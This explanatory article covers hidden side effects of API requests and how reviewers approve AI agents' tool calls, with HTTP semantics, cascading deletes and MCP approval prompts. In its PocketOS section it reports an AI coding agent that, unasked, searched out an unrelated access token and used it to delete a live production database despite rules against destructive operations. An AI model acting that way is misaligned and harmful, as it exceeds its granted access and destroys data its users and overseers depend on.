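# Hidden side effects of API requests: what the endpoint and arguments do not show

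## What does an API request show, and what does it leave out?

An application programming interface, or API, is the set of messages that one program can send to another to request an action. For example, a shop's website charges a card by sending a message to a payment company. The program that sends the message is the client, the one that receives it is the server, and the organisation that runs the server is the provider.

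Most public APIs use HTTP, the protocol of the web. An HTTP request names an endpoint, which is the address of the thing the client wants to act on, and a method, which is a verb such as GET, POST or DELETE. It usually carries arguments as well: an amount, a date, the number of a customer. The server answers with a response, which consists of a three-digit status code and sometimes some data. Here is an invented request, to an invented provider:

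```
DELETE /v1/customers/C-204
```

DELETE is the method, the rest of the line is the endpoint, and the only argument is C-204, a customer number. It is easy to see what is being requested, but much harder to tell what the server will do. It might delete one record and change nothing else, or it might also delete a subscription and a folder of files and remove several people's access.

For a long time this mattered mostly to programmers, who could read the provider's manual and test a call before relying on it. AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks for a person, write these requests as they work. A reviewer, usually a person but sometimes another program, then has to allow or refuse a call that the agent has only just written.

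### From a tool call to an approval prompt

A language model produces text and cannot send an HTTP request by itself. The application around it sends the request and gives the model a list of tools to choose from. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting such applications to outside systems. In MCP, the host is the application that runs the agent. The introduction from Model Context Protocol gives Claude Desktop and the code editor Visual Studio Code as examples. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to the host. It may run on the user's own machine or elsewhere; the error-tracking company Sentry, for example, runs one on its own platform. The standard has spread quickly. In July 2026, Model Context Protocol (2026) reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software libraries. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) gives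 a figure of more than 400 million, a fourfold increase within the year. Downloads measure use only loosely, because automated builds fetch the same library repeatedly.

Under Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), each tool has a name, a plain-language description and a schema, which formally lists its arguments. The host fetches these from every connected MCP server and passes them to the model. If a user asks an agent to clear out old customers, the model might pick `delete_customer` and write out its name with the argument `id = C-204`. The host intercepts that text and routes it to the right MCP server, which turns it into the DELETE request above, adds the account's access key and sends it to the provider. The response returns to the model along the same path. A tool does whatever its author programmed it to do, so one call to `delete_customer` could send five requests instead of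 one.

The host may ask the user for approval before forwarding the call. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the host is responsible for enforcing consent requirements and handling the user's decisions. The maintainers recommend on the protocol's tools page that a human always be able to deny a call and that hosts show the user the tool's inputs before making it. Practice varies, and OpenAI's developer guide says developers can either allow MCP calls automatically or require explicit approval.

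That decision can rest on very little information. In OpenAI's Java library, *Class ResponseInputItem.McpApprovalRequest* describes a request for human approval as an object with five fields: an identifier for the request, the name of the tool, the arguments, a label for the MCP server and a type. OpenRouter, which gives developers one interface to many models, illustrates the same kind of object with a tool named `delete_record`, whose only argument is the id 123. There is no field for whose record it is or what depends on it. A host could add these details to the prompt, but it would have to get them from somewhere other than the call.

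Model Context Protocol describes every request in MCP's latest revision as self-describing. This means only that each message now carries its own protocol version and client details, so any copy of the MCP server can handle it without a remembered session. The application behind the server can still keep state between requests. In a shopping example from Model Context Protocol, a tool creates a basket and returns the handle `bsk_a1b2c3`, which later calls pass back, while the basket's contents stay in the server's storage. A reviewer who had to approve a purchase of `bsk_a1b2c3` would see a complete and valid request but couldn't tell from it what was in the basket.

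### What makes a side effect hidden

A hidden side effect is a consequence of an API call that its endpoint, method and arguments do not show. The HTTP standard allows such effects. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, 2022) describes an example involving PUT, the method that replaces whatever is at an address with new content. If the address stands for the current version of an article, a successful PUT may also create a separate entry for the new version and add links between related versions, although the client specified neither.

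The requested effect is the removal of customer C-204. The distinction between a requested effect and a side effect is not entirely clear, since one could argue that deleting a customer includes cancelling their subscription. A workable test is whether a competent reader who had only the request could tell that this call would cancel a subscription. For C-204 no reader could, because the request doesn't show that the customer has one.

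Bugs and attacks can also have consequences that the request does not show, but they differ from hidden side effects. Fixing a bug removes its consequences, while hidden side effects remain after every bug is fixed because the server is working as its designers intended. In an attack, somebody has arranged the consequence against the caller's interest. For instance, the maintainers of Model Context Protocol warn that a malicious server can label a tool as read-only and delete the user's files anyway. A hidden side effect requires no ill will, and the account's owner may even have asked for it by changing a setting two years earlier.

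An effect can be hidden from a reviewer who has only the request, even if the provider has described it in public documentation. A reviewer with enough time could look it up, so this problem is much easier to fix than an effect nobody has written down. But the documentation can only state the general rule, such as that deleting a customer cancels any active subscription. The reviewer would still need account data to know whether customer C-204 has an active subscription when the request is made.

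### The outcome as a function

All of this fits in one line:

**outcome = F(request, server code, account settings, stored data, caller's permissions, time)**

The reactions of other parties follow the outcome. An approval prompt made only from the call shows the reviewer just one of six inputs, the request.

Suppose a business has two accounts with the same provider, one for testing and one for real customers, and each contains a customer numbered C-204. An agent sends the invented DELETE request from earlier in both accounts. The method, endpoint and argument are identical, and the access key that selects the account is sent separately, in a header. The live customer has two webhooks, which are requests the service sends automatically to another system when a chosen event occurs.

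| | Test account | Live account |
|---|---|---|
| Customer C-204 | An empty record left over from a test | A paying customer |
| Subscription | None | The server cancels it |
| Stored files | None | The server deletes them |
| Webhooks | None | The server notifies the accounting system and a delivery firm |
| Shared workspace | None | Four colleagues lose access |
| Response to the agent | 204 | 204 |

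The HTTP status code in the last row, 204, means that the server has carried out the action and has nothing further to send. Fielding lists it among the proper responses to a successful DELETE, so even an agent that reads its responses carefully could not tell the two accounts apart afterwards.

The results in this pair differ mostly because of the stored data, but each of the other inputs could change the result by itself. With different server code, the provider might archive the customer instead of erasing anything. Fielding defines DELETE as a request to remove the association between an address and its current function, and leaves what happens to the underlying data up to the implementation. With a different account setting, the files might stay for thirty days. If the agent's key had no rights over workspaces, the server might refuse the whole call, or delete the record and leave the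 workspace without an owner. If the request ran an hour before the monthly billing run, the final invoice would never go out, whereas an hour after it, the customer would have just paid for a month of service they could not use. The PocketOS deletion resembles the live account case, in that one delete request removed more of a software company's data than it named.

Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, point out that a call such as `book_flight` is a single step only from the caller's side. For the provider, it is a workflow "of unknown depth", made of operations the caller does not see. Their model has a separate entry for effects that outside parties produce. F likewise excludes reactions, because the provider's server computes the cancellation and sends the webhook but does not compute what the delivery firm does next, which might be to give C-204's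 slot to someone else. In one of their examples, a supplier acts on an offer that the sender later withdraws, and the withdrawal does not undo what the supplier has already done. Similarly, if the delivery firm has given the slot away, even a perfect restore of C-204 from a backup would not bring it back.

The function also puts a limit on what careful reading can achieve. Write *r* for the request and *x* for the other five inputs together, with *x₁* for the test account and *x₂* for the live one. The example then comes down to

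**F(r, x₁) ≠ F(r, x₂)**

A reviewer who sees only the request applies some rule *g(r)*, which gives the same verdict for both accounts because *r* is the same. If the right verdict is "allow" for the test record and "stop and ask" for the paying customer, *g* is wrong at least once. This is true whether *g* is an employee's judgment, a list of forbidden words or a very capable language model, because further thought about *r* cannot recover a fact that is only in *x*. A reviewer who refused every deletion would never lose a paying customer's files, but would never clear out a test record either.

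The argument is weaker than it may first seem, for two reasons. Reviewers usually know something about *x*, often which account is open and roughly what is in it. And for many requests, F hardly depends on *x* in any way that matters. A weather lookup for New York, for example, is much the same call in every account. The problem remains for calls like the deletion of C-204, which a reviewer can't properly assess without first fetching some of *x*.

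### Why requests are so short

Almost no API is designed so that every request states all its consequences, and the case against doing so is older than the web. In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, Parnas (1972) compared two designs for a small program that produces an alphabetical index. In the conventional design, every part of the program depended on how the lines of text were arranged in memory, so changing the arrangement meant changing every part. In Parnas's alternative, only one part depended on the arrangement and the others reached the text through a few short functions, so the same change affected only that part. Parnas called the principle information hiding, and chose each interface "to reveal as little as possible about its inner workings". He also faulted his own design for revealing too much, because it fixed the order of a list when the other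 parts needed only its contents.

Parnas expected three benefits from dividing programs well: separate teams could work with little communication, one part could change drastically without affecting the others, and a person could understand the system one part at a time. Web APIs extend these benefits to developers who have never met. A provider can replace its database without breaking the thousands of client programs that use its API. HTTP depends on this separation between interface and implementation. Fielding explains that the protocol can define what messages mean and how recipients should behave, but it "cannot be defined in terms of what occurs behind the interface".

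Account settings shorten requests further and apply the same policy to every program that uses the account. An administrator can decide once that accounting should hear about every cancelled subscription. If each request had to repeat that instruction, a programmer could forget to include it and accounting wouldn't be told, and changing the policy would mean updating every client. Most businesses would also rather set how long to keep files and who owns a new workspace at the account level than leave those decisions to individual programmers.

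Hiding design decisions behind an interface usually serves programmers well. It suits reviewers less well, partly because modern interfaces can hide different kinds of effects. In Parnas's index program, the hidden decisions affected speed and memory use, and the printed index could come out the same under either design. A modern service's interface may hide charges and messages to strangers, which matter a great deal to people outside the program. A programmer can cope by reading the manual once, trying the call in a test account and then writing code for an account whose contents are familiar. The reviewer of an agent's call may have only a tool name, a customer number and a few seconds.

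## Does the HTTP method tell you whether a call changes anything?

Providers can name their endpoints and arguments as they like, but an HTTP method such as GET or DELETE is supposed to mean the same thing on every server, whether it belongs to a bank or a weather service. *HTTP Semantics*, the standard that Fielding edited, defines these methods. It is RFC 9110, one of the numbered documents in which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) defines the internet's protocols. The method therefore gives a reviewer a quick rule that is often right: let every GET through and stop everything else. However, some GETs change things and a great many POSTs change nothing.

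### Safe and idempotent methods

A method is safe if "the client does not request, and does not expect, any state change" on the server. It is idempotent if several identical requests have the same intended effect on the server as one. Every safe method is also idempotent, because repeating a request for no change still requests no change.

| Method | What the client asks for | Safe | Idempotent |
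|---|---|---|---|
| GET | A copy of what is at the address | Yes | Yes |
| QUERY | The answer to a question in the request's body | Yes | Yes |
| PUT | To replace what is at the address, or create it | No | Yes |
| DELETE | To remove what is at the address | No | Yes |
| PATCH | To change part of what is at the address | No | No |
| POST | To process the body in whatever way the server defines | No | No |

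The body is the content that follows the endpoint and headers. PATCH and QUERY have their own standards, from 2010 and 2026. IANA's *Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP) Method Registry* (2014) is the official list of methods, with a column for each property. The "no" beside POST means only that the method gives no guarantee, so a particular POST may be harmless.

"Safe" describes what the client asks for, not what the server does. Fielding allows a server to do harmful things in response to a safe request. In one example, a user clicks on an advertisement to see a page, the browser sends a GET, and the server charges the advertiser, who sent no request. Fielding's reasoning is that the client did not request the charge and "cannot be held accountable for it". In a second example, the server logs every request, which might eventually fill the storage and make the server fail.

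The definition therefore determines who is responsible for a side effect, but a reviewer wants to know whether a request will have one. The software consultancy thoughtbot urged web developers to remember above all that "GET requests don't have side effects". This is sound advice for someone writing a server, but servers written by other people don't always follow it.

### The Google Web Accelerator

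On 4 May 2005 Google released a test version of Web Accelerator, a program that made browsing faster by fetching pages before the user asked for them. Within two days the software company 37signals had traced a series of vanished pages to it. The company told the story on its blog, in Signal v. Noise's *Google Web Accelerator* (2005). It went roughly like this:

1. A user logged in to Backpack, 37signals' personal organiser, and opened a page with links such as "delete this". An ordinary link sends a GET, so the server was deleting things in response to GETs.
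2. Web Accelerator ran on the user's own computer and saw whatever the user saw, including pages behind a login. It collected the links on the page and requested the content behind each one in advance.
3. A JavaScript confirmation ("Are you sure you want to delete this?") guarded some of the links. The browser runs that code when a person clicks. Web Accelerator sent the GET without a click, so the question never appeared.
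4. The server received a valid GET from a logged-in user and deleted the item.

Hicks (2005) reported in *Google's Accelerator Breaks Web Apps, Security* that a few customers had lost accounts on Backpack and Basecamp, both 37signals products. Jason Fried, the company's president, told him that the company blocked Web Accelerator within 30 minutes of finding the cause. Web Accelerator's prefetch requests carried a header that identified them, so the server could refuse them.

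Google had tried to avoid such links. Marissa Mayer, who directed its consumer web products, told Hicks that the program skipped addresses containing a question mark, because Google assumed that a link that deleted something would usually have one. Google was guessing the server's behaviour from the form of the request, and 37signals' links evidently did not fit that guess. One developer commenting on the blog had tried the program on admin pages with delete links and lost nothing, but another had lost important sales leads from a company database that morning.

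Developers disagreed about who was at fault. The 1999 version of the standard, then in force, stated that GET "SHOULD NOT have the significance of taking an action other than retrieval". Willison (2005), in *Fighting RFCs with RFCs*, pointed out that "SHOULD NOT" is officially defined to allow exceptions for valid reasons after careful thought. He argued that putting delete links behind a login was an acceptable compromise. David Heinemeier Hansson of 37signals argued similarly in the blog's comments that automatic programs had never before gone behind logins, and that many developers had therefore treated a login as reason enough for an exception. Willison partly changed his mind in later updates to his post, writing that developers who hadn't considered programs like Web Accelerator hadn't thought hard enough. Fried conceded that deletions should use buttons, which can send a POST.

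The wording has varied in strictness. In a still earlier version, which Connected: An Internet Encyclopedia reproduces, GET "should never" do anything but retrieve. RFC 9110 is stricter than both earlier versions on one point. If an address such as `page?do=delete` selects an unsafe action, its owner "MUST disable or disallow that action" for safe methods. But no one inspects servers for compliance, and stricter wording doesn't protect users if the server's developer never read it.

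An AI agent that is allowed to send any GET request without approval is in much the same position as Web Accelerator, because it acts with the user's access and assumes that a GET changes nothing. It also bypasses any confirmation built into the provider's web pages, since an API call never loads them.

Even a careful developer may give a GET request a side effect on purpose. Another commenter on Signal v. Noise described systems in which opening a record to edit it locks it for everyone else. The request deletes nothing and returns exactly the data the caller asked for, but an agent that read through all the records could lock everyone else in an office out of them.

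### How often a GET changes something

Khodayari and Pellegrino (2022), in *The State of the SameSite*, measured how often popular websites use GET for changes. They crawled the 1,000 highest-ranked sites and collected 42,571 URLs from 922 of them. A script then counted every form with an anti-forgery token as a state-changing request. Such a token lets a site check that a submission came from its own pages. Of the 6,951 requests counted, 6,230 used POST and 721 (10.3%), from 88 sites, used GET. This method would wrongly count a harmless search form that had a token, and it would miss a delete link like Backpack's, which isn't a form.

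*A preliminary study on the adoption and effectiveness of SameSite cookies* (Compagna, Jonker and colleagues, 2021) combined two collections of requests, from 74 websites in all, in which researchers had marked by hand the ones that changed something after login. Of the 991 marked requests, 126 used GET, just under 13%. The paper's headline figure of around 14% is slightly too high for GET alone because it also includes cross-site requests that use other methods. About 30% of the GETs in the larger collection were logouts, which are a nuisance but destroy nothing. One user of Web Accelerator told Hicks that it signed him out of his email as soon as he had signed in.

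The two results are only partly independent. Khodayari and Pellegrino ran their own crawl, which is separate evidence, but they also applied their token test to the larger of those two collections and got 12.8%. The closest agreement between the papers therefore comes partly from shared data.

Neither percentage is the chance that a given GET will change something. Both are shares of the state-changing requests, and a reviewer looking at a GET needs the share of GETs. The larger collection allows a rough estimate. It contains 6,204 requests, of which 924 changed something, and 121 of those were GETs. If nearly all of the other 5,280 requests were also GETs, then

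**121 / (121 + 5,280) ≈ 2%**

of GETs changed anything. The true share would be higher if many of the harmless requests were POSTs.

*When POST Becomes GET* (2026) describes a crawler that recorded the POSTs a real browser sent, resent them to the same endpoints as GETs, and compared the responses. It captured POSTs on 3,200 sites, and on 12.7% of these (4.1% of all sites tested) the server treated at least one converted request as equivalent. This means that on some servers the method makes little difference to how the code behind an endpoint handles a request. The figures don't measure how many GETs change something, because the crawler recorded POSTs of every kind, including ones sent while a page loaded.

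All these figures concern websites, and the public APIs that agents call may differ. The nearest evidence is *REST in Pieces* (2025), a study of 40 web applications built by students, who are still learning the rule that GET only retrieves data. An automatic checker found breaches of that rule in 33 of the applications (83%). *RESTRuler* (2024) presents the checker and a benchmark of it on over 2,300 public API descriptions. The checker reads only an API's description, so it cannot catch a GET that deletes something if the description doesn't mention the deletion. Large commercial APIs probably do much better than the students' applications, because their customers' software caches and repeats GETs all day and customers would soon notice a deletion. This is a guess, and none of these studies tests it.

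### Reads that travel by POST

The opposite error is to take a harmless POST for a change. Developers have good reasons to send reads by POST, which Reschke, Snell and Bishop (2026), in *The HTTP QUERY Method*, set out. A GET has to fit its whole question into the address, and an address passes through many systems whose length limits the client can't know. Systems are also more likely to record addresses in their logs than bodies, which is a bad place for a sensitive search. Developers therefore put the question in the body and send a POST, as in this example from the standard:

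```
POST /feed
q=foo&limit=10&sort=-published
```

This request asks for ten items and changes nothing, but a reviewer can't tell that from the method without specific knowledge of the server. According to InfoQ's *IETF Publishes RFC 10008, Adding the QUERY Method for Safe Requests* (2026), the search engine Elasticsearch and GraphQL, a language in which clients specify exactly which data they want, both use this kind of request for complex reads.

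Some protocols send reads and deletions alike through a single POST endpoint. GraphQL services commonly work like this, and a keyword in the body, `query` or `mutation`, separates a read from a change. JSON-RPC, a simple format for asking another program to run an operation, also names the operation in the body. As a developer's post on bubbles.town explains, this means that every call has to be a POST. MCP uses JSON-RPC. When a host reaches an MCP server over HTTP, looking up customer C-204 and deleting that customer look like this, in simplified form:

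```
POST /mcp
{"method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "get_customer", "arguments": {"id": "C-204"}}}

POST /mcp
{"method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "delete_customer", "arguments": {"id": "C-204"}}}
```

The HTTP method and the endpoint are identical, and so is a field in the bodies that is, confusingly, also named `method`. Only the tool's name differs. If the MCP server runs on the user's own computer, it usually exchanges messages with the host without HTTP, so there is no HTTP method.

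The MCP server may then send its own request to the provider with a more informative method, such as GET or DELETE. The host never sees this second request, so it can't show it to a reviewer. The host has to rely on the tool's name and description, and perhaps on `readOnlyHint`, a label that a tool's author can use to declare that the tool only reads.

A rule that holds every POST for approval would hold every MCP call over HTTP, including lookups. Someone who has already approved forty searches in a morning is unlikely to read the next prompt carefully, and could approve a deletion without noticing.

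### What QUERY repairs

The IETF published the QUERY standard as RFC 10008 in June 2026. InfoQ describes QUERY as the first new standard method since PATCH. A QUERY request carries its query in the body, as POST can, but it is safe and idempotent by definition. The search above becomes `QUERY /feed` with the same body, and anyone who sees the request can tell that it is a read without knowing how the server works. If the connection breaks, the client can send the request again.

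An earlier proposal, IETF's *The Safe Response Header Field* (1998), let servers mark a POST as safe to repeat, but the mark arrived in the response, too late for someone deciding whether to send the first request. The IETF reclassified the proposal as historic in 2021. QUERY puts the declaration in the request, so a reviewer can read it before the request is sent.

With QUERY, the client still declares what it wants. Under Reschke and colleagues' definition, the client does not request or expect a change to the target, but the server may create new resources, for example to store the results. As in the advertising example, a server can charge somebody for a QUERY just as it can for a GET. A careless developer could also delete records in response to a QUERY.

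QUERY will be of limited use until it is widely adopted, which InfoQ expects to take years. The standard adds QUERY alongside GET and POST without replacing either, and as long as many servers lack it, a POST may still be an ordinary search. QUERY also wouldn't sort MCP's calls by itself. Somebody would first have to work out which tools only read and declare that truthfully, which is harder than choosing the right method.

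### Why an idempotent DELETE can still be disastrous

DELETE is idempotent, which can sound reassuring. Write *s* for everything stored on the server and *d(s)* for what is stored after the request. Leaving aside logs and other extras, idempotence means that

**d(d(s)) = d(s)**

The equation compares the result of the second request with that of the first, but it doesn't measure how far *d(s)* is from *s*. A request that erases an entire database satisfies it, because nothing is left for the second attempt to erase. In the live account, the first DELETE for C-204 cancels the subscription, removes the files and cuts off four colleagues. Sending it again does no further harm of that kind.

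PUT can also destroy data, though the risk is less obvious. It replaces what is at the address, so a client that sends only a new phone number may erase the customer's name and billing details. The request is still idempotent, because repeating it has the same effect as sending it once. A POST that adds a comment to a draft is not idempotent, but repeating it creates a duplicate comment at worst.

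RFC 9110 distinguishes idempotent methods because a client can repeat such a request if the connection fails before the response arrives, whether or not the server acted on the first attempt. POST is not defined as idempotent, so some providers offer an idempotency key, a unique value that lets the server recognise a repeated request. DELETE is idempotent, but the guarantee covers only the intended effect. The server may still log each attempt separately, and the definition doesn't rule out sending a notification each time.

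### What a reviewer can infer from the method

Under RFC 9110, software should distinguish safe from unsafe methods when it presents possible actions to a user, so that the user knows an action is unsafe before it happens. This is a sensible minimum for a host that can see the method. Developers have little reason to use PUT, PATCH or DELETE for a lookup, so these methods are good evidence that the caller wants a change. A host that always stops these calls for review will rarely waste the reviewer's time, although the method doesn't show how big the change is.

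GET and QUERY are good evidence that the caller wants no change, but weaker evidence that none will occur. That is usually enough to treat a call as making no changes when the endpoint is documented, the provider is established and little is at stake. It isn't enough when the address contains a word such as `delete`, `cancel` or `send`, or when the provider charges for each request. A reviewer learns almost nothing from the POST method alone and has to look in the body for the operation's name, which its author chose and which may not describe everything the operation does.

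When an agent proposes to DELETE customer C-204, the method is a good reason to pause and review the call. To decide whether to allow it, the reviewer has to find out what else the server will delete along with the customer.

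## Why can one delete request remove more than it names?

Most stored objects depend on others. A file sits in a folder, the folder belongs to a workspace, and the workspace belongs to a customer. When a program asks to delete the customer, the server can refuse, leave the dependent objects without an owner, or delete them too, which is called a cascading delete. A database definition or product rule usually determines the outcome in advance, and the request does not show it.

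### Foreign keys

A relational database keeps its data in tables, with one row for each object. The row for a file has a column that holds the identifier of the file's folder. This column is a foreign key, and the database guarantees that it never points to a folder that doesn't exist. Deleting a folder would break the guarantee, so the designer of the table can specify what should happen to the files:

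```
CREATE TABLE files (
  id         text PRIMARY KEY,
  folder_id  text REFERENCES folders (id) ON DELETE CASCADE
);
```

With `ON DELETE CASCADE`, deleting a folder also deletes every file that points to it. `ON DELETE SET NULL` keeps the files but clears their reference to the folder, and `ON DELETE RESTRICT` blocks the deletion of a folder that still has files. Standard SQL doesn't cascade unless the designer specifies it, but designers often do, to avoid writing the clean-up code themselves.

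Cascades also form chains. Suppose the invented provider from the earlier examples holds these rows for C-204, the paying customer, and every foreign key cascades:

| Table | Each row depends on | Rows |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | – | 1 |
| Subscriptions | The customer | 1 |
| Workspaces | The customer | 1 |
| Memberships | The workspace | 4 |
| Folders | The workspace | 30 |
| Files | A folder (40 in each) | 1,200 |
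| Saved versions | A file (3 of each) | 3,600 |
| Comments | A file (2 on each) | 2,400 |
| **Total** | | **7,237** |

One identifier in the request leads to the deletion of 7,237 rows. Deleting a row also deletes every row that depends on it through a cascading key, then every row that depends on those, and so on. The total grows quickly because the counts multiply at each level. The saved versions alone account for 30 × 40 × 3 = 3,600 rows. Deletion doesn't cascade in the other direction, so deleting a comment removes only the comment.

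If 24 invoices also point to the customer, the result depends on the rule for their foreign key, which is set in the definition of a table that the request doesn't mention. With `SET NULL`, the database deletes the same 7,237 rows and keeps the 24 invoices, but they no longer show who owed the money. With `RESTRICT`, even one invoice makes the database refuse the whole deletion.

The database's reply doesn't show the difference in scale either. PostgreSQL, a widely used database, returns `DELETE 1` because it counts only the row in the customers table. It also runs the cascade with the permissions of the dependent table's owner, so an account that is allowed to delete customers but not files can still delete all 1,200 files by deleting the customer.

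The number of deleted rows is a poor measure of harm. Losing four memberships locks four people out of their work, while nobody may ever miss the 2,400 comments.

### Owner references and containers

In Kubernetes, a system for running programs across a group of servers, a Deployment describes a program that should be running. The Deployment creates a ReplicaSet, which creates copies of the program, called Pods, and keeps a chosen number of them running. Each ReplicaSet and Pod has an owner reference that identifies the object that created it. After someone deletes the Deployment, a background process called the garbage collector finds objects whose owner no longer exists and deletes them too.

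A Kubernetes delete request can include a propagation policy, which determines what happens to the object's dependents. For a Deployment with one ReplicaSet and 20 Pods, the `Background` policy deletes the Deployment immediately and the other 21 objects soon afterwards. `Foreground` deletes the same 22 objects, but deletes the Deployment last. `Orphan` deletes only the Deployment and leaves the 20 Pods running. If the client omits the policy, a reviewer has to know the default to tell what the request will delete. For a Deployment, the default is `Background`.

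Deleting a container can also delete everything inside it. In Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, every resource belongs to a resource group, and deleting the group deletes all the machines, databases and disks in it, even if they are unrelated. If a colleague put a live database into a group named `test-2024`, a request to delete `test-2024` will delete that database too, although the request looks like routine cleanup.

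### What providers do with the dependents

Providers can also write these rules into their own application code, where a cascade can reach another company's system. At the payment company Stripe, a request to delete a customer takes only the customer's identifier. According to Stripe's *Delete a customer*, the request permanently deletes the customer, immediately cancels any active subscriptions and removes all card details. A successful response contains the identifier, the object type and `"deleted": true`, with nothing about subscriptions. An agent that deleted an apparent duplicate record could end a paying customer's subscription, and the shop would have to ask for the card details again.

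Other services that work with Stripe handle deletion differently. The newsletter service Buttondown warns that deleting a subscriber does not cancel the Stripe subscription behind it, so someone removed from the mailing list could still be paying. The billing service Autumn has an argument named `delete_in_stripe`. If it is true, the deletion extends to the customer's record and subscriptions at Stripe; if it is false, which is the default, both stay as they are. Three calls that all delete a customer can therefore differ in whether that person is still paying the next month. Autumn's version is the easiest to review because the choice can appear in the request.

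At GitHub, which hosts software projects, the result depends on a setting. A project lives in a repository, and other people can make their own copies of it, known as forks. According to GitHub's *Deleting a repository*, deleting a private repository deletes all its forks, while deleting a public one deletes none. The API call is the same in both cases:

```
DELETE /repos/acme/tools
```

The call has no argument for forks and does not show whether `acme/tools` is private. If it is, the request may destroy work that colleagues have saved only in their forks. If the repository is public, one of its public forks becomes the new upstream repository, which then receives proposed changes from the others, according to an older GitHub page, *Changing the visibility of a network*.

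GitHub can restore some deleted repositories within 90 days, but it warns that their team permissions are deleted permanently. A fork can also disappear without any request to delete something. GitHub's *What happens to forks when a repository is deleted or changes visibility?*, written for a version of its self-hosted product, warns that removing a person's access to a private repository deletes that person's forks of it, though not the copies on their own computer.

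### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. In April 2026 it kept its live database with Railway, a cloud hosting company. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the loss of that data in a post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

An AI agent in the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes. It came across a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a Railway volume, which is a virtual disk. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. It searched for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it to send one request, which in shortened form was:

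```
POST /graphql/v2
{"query": "mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: \"3d2c42fb-...\") }"}
```

Railway's server checked the token, accepted the request and deleted the volume, which held the live database. Crane says this took nine seconds. Railway's backups of the volume also disappeared from his account, and his most recent usable copy was three months old.

The next morning, people arrived at rental counters to collect cars, and the businesses had no record of them. PocketOS restored the old copy, and Crane spent the day helping customers reconstruct bookings from Stripe payments, calendars and emails. Stripe was still billing the newest customers, but their accounts were missing from the restored database.

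Reports disagree about the date. Crane posted on Saturday 25 April that the deletion had happened "yesterday afternoon", which makes it Friday 24 April. The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* page gives the same date. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, an ABC News report, calls Sunday the day after the incident, apparently counting from Crane's post.

The length of the outage is also uncertain. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* describes a 30-hour outage, but Crane's "30+ hours" was how long he had been waiting to hear whether Railway could recover the data. By then his customers were working again, with large gaps in their records.

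Railway recovered the data. Leib reports that Crane announced the recovery on Sunday, and that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said it took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in contact. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces the announcement with Monday's date, perhaps because of a time-zone difference. Either way, PocketOS was without its recent data for about two days.

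Railway gave its own account that Tuesday in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, where Abdelwahab confirmed that the API had deleted volumes immediately, with no way to undo it, while Railway's web dashboard allowed 48 hours to reverse the same action. He attributed the missing backups to "a cascading delete on the model", which made them look unavailable in the dashboard. Railway also keeps separate disaster backups at another site, which customers do not control. He doesn't specify which copy Railway used for the recovery. Crane couldn't reach the backups himself that weekend, whether Railway had erased them or only the records that led to them.

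*How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, an earlier Railway post by Abdelwahab, includes a function that deletes a volume immediately unless it receives a user, the identifier of a staged change and a flag asking for a delay. Staged changes are edits that a person makes in the dashboard and reviews before applying. A bare API call has no staged change, so the PocketOS request may well have triggered immediate deletion, though neither post traces the request through this function.

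### What the agent got wrong and what the call concealed

The agent made several mistakes unrelated to hidden side effects. It chose to delete something its task didn't require it to delete, used a token it had not been given for that purpose, and did not check which environment the volume belonged to. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. That is weak evidence of the cause, since a language model composes such an explanation afterwards, but it is consistent with the agent's other actions. Crane says Cursor's instructions and PocketOS's own project rules told the agent not to run destructive operations, but they didn't prevent the call.

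A reviewer could have caught the first mistake from the request alone. The HTTP method was an uninformative POST, but `volumeDelete` is hard to misread, and nobody had asked for a deletion. The other facts that mattered were elsewhere:

| What the reviewer needed to know | In the request? | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|
| The call deletes a volume | Yes | – |
| The volume holds live customer data | No | PocketOS's project on Railway |
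| The backups will become unavailable | No | In part, a caveat in Railway's documentation |
| The dashboard's 48-hour delay does not apply | No | Railway's staff had explained this on its forum |
| The token works outside staging | No | The token's access level |

If Crane *had* asked the agent to delete an unused staging volume, a request with the wrong identifier would have looked exactly like the right one, and a careful reviewer might have approved it.

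A similar incident had occurred eleven days earlier, without any mention of an AI agent. In *Postgress volume lost*, a post on Railway's forum, antjanlaban (2026) described a database that would not start because two volumes were attached at the same place. The customer used `volumeDelete` to delete one of them, the one with the live data. A Railway employee replied that the API deleted immediately and permanently, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. Months before, in *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*, tlonny had asked on the same forum about the danger to backups, worried about accidentally wiping a live volume and then finding the backups gone too.

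Crane blames Railway more than Cursor, while Computing found many users on X who thought PocketOS was at least as responsible. The two companies' accounts conflict on whether Railway's tokens could be restricted. Crane wrote that they could not and that every one was "effectively root", meaning it could do anything. Abdelwahab lists narrower tokens, including a single-project token that can be limited to one environment, but concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the right choice obvious. Crane is right that a token for managing domains should not be able to delete a database. Even the narrower tokens Abdelwahab lists limit where a token works, not which operations it can perform, apart from a separate login method for third-party apps.

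### Refusals and force flags

The simplest protection is for the server to refuse to delete anything that still has dependents. Google's public API design guidance recommends this as the default for objects that can have children. If a client wants the children deleted too, it has to set a field named `force` to true. For C-204, that would look like this:

```
DELETE /v1/customers/C-204              → error: the customer has dependents
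DELETE /v1/customers/C-204?force=true   → deletes 7,237 rows
```

In the test account, where C-204 is an empty record, the first request would succeed. A refusal deletes nothing, and the caller learns from it that the record has dependents, which the first request did not show. A reviewer who then sees `force=true` knows that the caller requested a cascade, but not whether it will remove three rows or seven thousand. A dry run that lists the dependents could supply the number.

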